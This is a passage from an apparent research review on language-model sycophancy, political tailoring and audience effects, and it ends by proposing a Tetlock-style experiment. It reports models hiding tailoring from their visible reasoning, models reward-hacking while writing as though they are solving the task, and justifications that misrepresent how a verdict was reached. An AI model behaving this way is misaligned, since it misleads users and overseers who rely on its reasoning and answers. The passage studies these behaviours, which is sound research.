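The same thing could happen with political tailoring. If a developer penalised reasoning such as "this user is conservative, so I should favour restrictions", the model could learn to leave out such sentences and keep adjusting its answers. Researchers who read only the reasoning might wrongly conclude that the tailoring had stopped. Comparing the answers that different users receive would avoid this mistake.

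Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalises its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model learned to take shortcuts while writing as though they were solving the problem. A likely reason is that the starting model wrote ordinary problem-solving text, so the penalty favoured keeping that text even after the model's behaviour changed.

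### Whether there is an opinion to conceal

When a model agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, researchers can compare its internal activity with the truth. They can't make that comparison when a model answers whether abortion should be legal. The model may also have had no earlier view on that question to abandon.

In Pandey's experiments, when models agreed with contested claims that have no factual answer, many of the same heads responded as for factual errors, but they produced an almost unrelated pattern. Silencing the shared heads changed agreement with opinions only slightly, and in varying directions. So the evidence that a model registers a user's factual mistake doesn't extend to political agreement.

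*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared the two kinds of agreement more directly. In each conversation, the user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, and the assistant corrected the claim or took a neutral position. The user then objected, and the researchers recorded whether the model gave in. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish replies in which the model gave in from replies in which it didn't. If the two kinds of agreement look alike inside a model, a probe trained on one should also work on the other. The table gives the probability that a probe ranks a reply in which the model gave in above one in which it didn't, so 0.50 is equivalent to guessing.

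| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | Factual claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual claims | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Factual claims | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The two kinds of agreement were very similar in Gemma and much more distinct in Llama, so a result about factual sycophancy in one model may be weak evidence about political sycophancy in another. Even in Gemma, the probes don't reveal a hidden opinion, because they read the model's activity at the end of its reply and may only detect that the reply expressed agreement. Also, a different model, GPT-5 mini, wrote the assistant's neutral first answer, so giving in didn't mean that the tested model had abandoned its own view.

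The case that models have no stable political opinions starts from pretraining, which doesn't require a model to settle on one political outlook. Without one, its answers vary with the asker, the wording and chance. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, one sentence about the asker moved five of the six models across the political centre. On this view, a model that gives liberals and conservatives opposite answers isn't hiding anything, because neither answer is more its own than the other.

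An answer can vary and still have a stable tendency behind it. People also shift their stated opinions when they expect a discussion, and mostly return to their earlier opinions if it is cancelled. When Huang and Zhang replaced models' usual moral verdicts with the opposite ones, most models tended to go back to their usual verdicts. Some political answers hardly change. All six assistants Timoneda tested condemned Nazism, whoever was asking.

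Both arguments can be right about different questions. Asking whether a model's shifted answer is sincere makes sense only if the model otherwise gives much the same answer across repeated attempts, different wordings and different askers. The honesty benchmark partly checks this by asking three times and allowing that a model may have no belief. Many models would probably answer only some questions about abortion or immigration consistently enough to meet this condition.

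Even if a model had a stable answer, it would be hard to tell from its internal activity whether that answer was its own view. If a model gives a liberal answer by default but the opposite answer to a conservative user, researchers could look for signs of the liberal answer while it responds to that user. A model that can write convincingly for both sides must represent what liberals think even when it answers as a conservative would, so finding the liberal answer could mean that it is concealing its view or just that it represents what other people believe.

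A model can also mislead people without concealing anything. If it has no settled view and gives opposite verdicts to a liberal and a conservative, both are misleading because they present an adjustment to the user as the model's own judgement.

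## Unstated audiences and the limits of the comparison with people

People tend to reason in more complex ways when they must justify their views to someone whose opinions they don't know. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether language models do the same, though a few recent experiments come close. In a direct test, researchers would tell a model that it will have to justify its answer, say nothing about the audience's views, and score the reasoning the model writes before answering.

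### Telling a model who will see its answer

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, hard multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a remark from the user endorsing a wrong answer. Some prompts told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond, and others said that only an independent grader would see it. The remark pulled the models toward the wrong answer by about the same amount either way. The researchers also checked that the models understood who would receive the answer and could use this information when it mattered.

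People usually move back toward their old opinion when an expected discussion is called off, whereas these models followed the user even when the user would never know. This counts against the idea that models agree to please the user. But every prompt said that only factual correctness would affect the model's score, which removed much of the reason to adjust answers to the audience. The models also replied with a single letter, so the experiment can't show whether the audience affected their reasoning.

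Shapira, Cheng and Orgad suggest that models treat a claim in the prompt as evidence and give the user's claims too much weight. The same wrong answer swayed models far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it came from someone the user had asked.

An experiment with GPT-5.2 is closer to Tetlock's unknown audience, because the model was told that it had observers but not what they thought. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates in which four copies of the model argued about whether AI is conscious. Depending on the debate, the instructions said that people, an automated system, or nobody was evaluating the copies, or that university researchers were the audience but would not evaluate them.

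The copies' vocabulary became 24.9 per cent more varied over a debate when university researchers were evaluating them, 20.6 per cent when nobody was watching and 17.7 per cent when the researchers watched without evaluating. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically significant. Messages were about 3 per cent longer when the researchers watched without evaluating. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found on a close reading that copies under evaluation used more numbered lists and headings but made much the same arguments.

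This suggests that observers changed the form of the arguments more than their substance. However, the researchers did not score integrative complexity, and a wider vocabulary is a poor substitute for it. Every copy also faced three opponents who could object to what it wrote, so even the unobserved debates involved some accountability.

### Asking a model to defend its verdict

Asking for reasons can change a model's decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), most models chose more rationally between risky options when they had to add a one-sentence explanation. Choices were often less rational when models had to give a full mathematical explanation instead. However, the models were not told that anyone would challenge their explanations.

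Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, did challenge them. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clear answer and collected the reasoning that preceded each verdict and the justification written for the reader. An AI judge identified the type of argument in each text and asked the model the standard critical questions for that type. Two judges then scored whether the premises of the model's defence were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion.

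The models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, on every measure except one, where nearly all defences scored close to the maximum. Every model that could be compared used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the justifications. A reader who sees only the justification may therefore be misled about how the model reached its verdict.

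Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models write their reasoning with no sign that anyone will read it, while habits from writing for users make them less likely to list trade-offs. This would resemble the gap between private notes and public answers in Tetlock's 1983 experiment. But a model defending its justification could see only that text, while a model defending its reasoning could see both, and the extra material may explain its advantage.

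This is not yet Tetlock's test, because the researchers did not vary the audience. Every model faced the same kind of questions from a judge whose views it did not know, so we can't compare the results with those for a known audience or no audience. The models also wrote their reasoning before learning that anyone would question it, whereas Tetlock's participants expected to justify themselves from the start. The scores measure how well an argument holds up, so a one-sided argument can still score well.

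The answers to the critical questions give limited evidence about defensive bolstering. Most of the models kept a largely stable position under questioning. When a model shifted, it usually weakened or qualified a claim, and models contradicted or abandoned the original argument in only 2.1 per cent of the scored defences. These qualifications differ from the one-sided reasons that people gave in 1989 after taking a stand. But each critical question is about a possible weakness, so a model that qualifies its claim may only be answering the question.

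### Hiding the user's side from the model

Researchers can also make a known audience unknown by removing what the model knows about the user. Christian and Mazor (2026) found in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that asking a model to disregard this information works much less well. They wrote up 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about cleaning, with an account from each side. Every prompt contained both accounts, one labelled as the user's and the other as the opponent's. They then swapped the labels, so any change in the verdict had to come from knowing which side the user was on.

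They measured the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model would take a given side. Labelling an account as the user's raised this figure by an average of 9.34 for GPT-4.1, which means

new odds = old odds × e^9.34, or about 11,000 times the old odds

For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the increase was 16.10. These multipliers are so large partly because odds grow quickly as a probability approaches 100 per cent. A change from 99 to 99.99 per cent multiplies the odds by about 100 but rarely changes the verdict.

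Qwen still showed an effect of more than 11 when told not to favour the user, to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know. Most such instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 against the user. The model seems to have corrected for a bias without an accurate estimate of its size.

Christian and Mazor then gave each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself, which had read the same dispute with the parties given labels such as Person D and Person Q. This reduced the bias far more than any instruction had. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict in 79 per cent of cases, but more often when the verdict favoured the user (83 per cent) than when it didn't (76 per cent). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That goes further than the evidence, because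 the model could still see which side was the user's, and this label may have influenced its final answer as before. They also mention letting the blinded copy answer the user directly, which would avoid the problem.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, developed a method that edits the user's message before the model answers it. The system finds any statement of identity and uses a model to check whether removing it would change the information needed for the answer. If not, the system rewrites the question without the statement. After the model answers, the system can adapt the answer's style to the user, but it discards the adapted version if the meaning has changed.

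They tested 18 identities, covering education, religion, race, employment, age and gender, on questions where these should make no difference. They measured bias as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean for all of them. Across three models and four tests, the method reduced bias by an average of 66.3 per cent. Instructing the models not to use the user's identity had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased bias. Removing identities did little harm to the answers. On a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3.3 70B was right 80.5 per cent of the time with the method and 80.3 per cent when users had mentioned no identity.

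The method would be harder to apply to politics, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. They excluded opinion questions because a user's identity may be relevant to the best answer. Their system removes only explicit statements of identity, so a loaded term such as "illegal immigrants" could still reveal the user's politics.

A model that never sees the user's opinion can still learn from other sources, though it loses anything the user got right. Making the model more resistant to the user can also make it resist those other sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models which resisted users also tended to resist reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion 27 per cent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected some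 useful corrections. Zeroing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in two small models likewise made them less responsive to experts and reference works.

Hiding the user's views from a model leaves it no known position to move toward. People who don't know their audience's views also tend to look harder for objections, but the two blinding experiments can't show whether models do this, because neither measured how complex the reasoning was. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a blinded model may still adapt to the kind of person it assumes is asking.

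### Why human habits might carry over to models

Much of the text that models learn from was written for a particular audience. Writers often leave out objections when they expect readers to agree and answer them when they expect doubt, so a model that predicts text well has to learn something about how writers adjust to their readers. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes models' cognitive biases partly to human errors reflected in their training text. Human raters could add to the effect by rewarding answers they would expect from a tactful person. If models learn these habits from text, the effects of an audience should appear before preference training and resemble the human ones. Pretrained models already tend to side with users, but nobody has shown that they reason in more complex ways for an unknown audience.

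Language models show some other human biases but not all of them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models for six well-known biases in managerial decisions. Only anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to an irrelevant number, clearly appeared in the models as it does in people. On four others, including escalation of commitment, all seven models leaned the opposite way on average, although with five scenarios per bias, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. A bias common in people can therefore be absent or reversed in models, perhaps because their training text also contains many warnings about it.

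*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) suggests that models can learn people's rules as well as their habits. Wang tested models in 12 configurations. Each played an auditor who estimated a figure in a company's accounts, such as how much customers would fail to pay. Someone then said that the estimate was too high or too low, without giving new evidence. The models revised their estimates for the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank and a reviewer from another firm, but in most configurations they did not do so for the client's finance chief. When the partner or the client also hinted at a career benefit, the models revised less and described the offer as a threat to their independence.

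Human auditors sometimes give way to clients, and career incentives are usually expected to make this worse, although recent evidence is mixed. Professional standards list these pressures as threats to independence. The models may have behaved as auditing texts say auditors should, while giving way to colleagues whom the independence rules don't warn against.

### Reputation, effort and reward

People have reasons to care about an audience that don't apply to models. A person who sounds foolish may have to face the same listener again, and someone who displeases a manager may lose a promotion. A model has no career to protect, and it normally carries no reputation from one conversation to the next. If reputation is what makes people conform, changing who will see the answer or what the audience can offer should make little difference to a model. The comparison between the user and the private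 grader fits this prediction. The auditing experiment doesn't, because the career hint changed the models' answers, though in the direction that professional rules recommend. A model can therefore respond to a description of stakes that don't affect it.

People can save themselves some thinking by agreeing with a known audience, whereas how much reasoning a model writes depends largely on its training and the developer's settings. In Kraishan's experiment, GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 reasoning tokens on average whether the limit was 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model wrote more than 1,000 even when the setting was zero. If models don't save effort as people do, their reasoning should be no simpler for a known audience than for an unknown one. A model could still have learned to write more when a prompt suggests that the task is difficult, so researchers would need to measure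 the length of the reasoning.

More reasoning might not help in any case, since none of the models Kraishan tested became reliably less biased as they used more tokens. Telling models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, although the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = .057). If an unknown audience improves a model's judgement, it may do so by changing what the model considers, without making it reason for longer.

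People adjust to the listener they expect, whereas preference training adjusts a model toward whatever raters rewarded. Two copies of a model that learned from the same text but were trained on different raters' choices should therefore respond differently to the same audience. If the raters liked balanced answers to contested questions, the model might write balanced answers for everyone. Its reasoning would then already be complex when the prompt mentioned no audience, and telling it to expect one would add little complexity.

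### A direct test

The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues could separate these possibilities with few changes. A model would give its view on a political issue in one of the same eight conditions. The prompt would say either that the model doesn't have to justify its answer or that it must justify it to someone whose views are unknown, liberal or conservative. It would ask for the model's thoughts before or after the answer. As in 1989, the instructions would say that the audience will see the answer but not the thoughts. They should also describe every audience as well informed, since Tetlock told Beck that people think more self-critically only for an audience they respect.

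Researchers would run the test on versions of the same model saved before and after preference training. A model that has only been pretrained may not follow the instructions, so the best comparison is between the version trained on sample conversations and the version that has also had preference training. The pretrained version could complete a transcript of the experiment instead, but its results would be harder to compare.

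One useful control would mention a liberal or conservative reader without asking for justification, to separate the effect of knowing the audience from the effect of being accountable to it. Another would tell the model to consider objections without mentioning an audience. If this instruction has the same effect as an unknown audience, the prospect of justification may affect the model only as a request for a thorough answer would.

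Software could do much of the scoring. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used the program AutoIC to score forecasters' written reasons for integrative complexity, and separately for how much they weighed opposing views. In earlier research, the second score was among the best predictors of a forecaster's accuracy. Human scorers who don't know the condition should check a sample, because a model can mention the other side without taking it seriously. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* describes reasoning that raises a drawback and then dismisses it as minor without justification. Scorers should record such dismissals separately and compare texts of similar length.

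Adding issues helps more than adding repetitions, because asking about the same issue again mostly repeats the same measurement. With 100 issues, eight conditions, two versions of the model and 20 runs of each combination, the main test would need 32,000 answers, about as many as Törnberg and Schimmel collected. The issues should include some on which the model leans right or has no clear lean, so that its answers can shift in either direction.

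The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Stated position | Complexity of the thoughts | Effect of preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits learned from human text | Moves toward a known audience, mainly when thoughts come first | Highest for an unknown audience before answering; falls after answering | Small |
| Raters' rewards | Moves toward a known audience in either order | Similar for every audience | Large |
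| Treating justification as an instruction | No movement caused by the need to justify | Higher for all three audiences than for none, in either order | Depends on how much it improves instruction-following |

More than one explanation could be right. If a model showed the human pattern before preference training and moved further toward known audiences afterwards, that would suggest that raters strengthened a habit it had already learned.

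A second experiment could test whether accountability makes a model more accurate. In Tetlock and Kim's experiment, accountability improved people's predictions only if they learned of it before they saw the evidence. A model can still read the evidence when it is told about accountability afterward, so telling it late should help almost as much as telling it early, if either helps at all.
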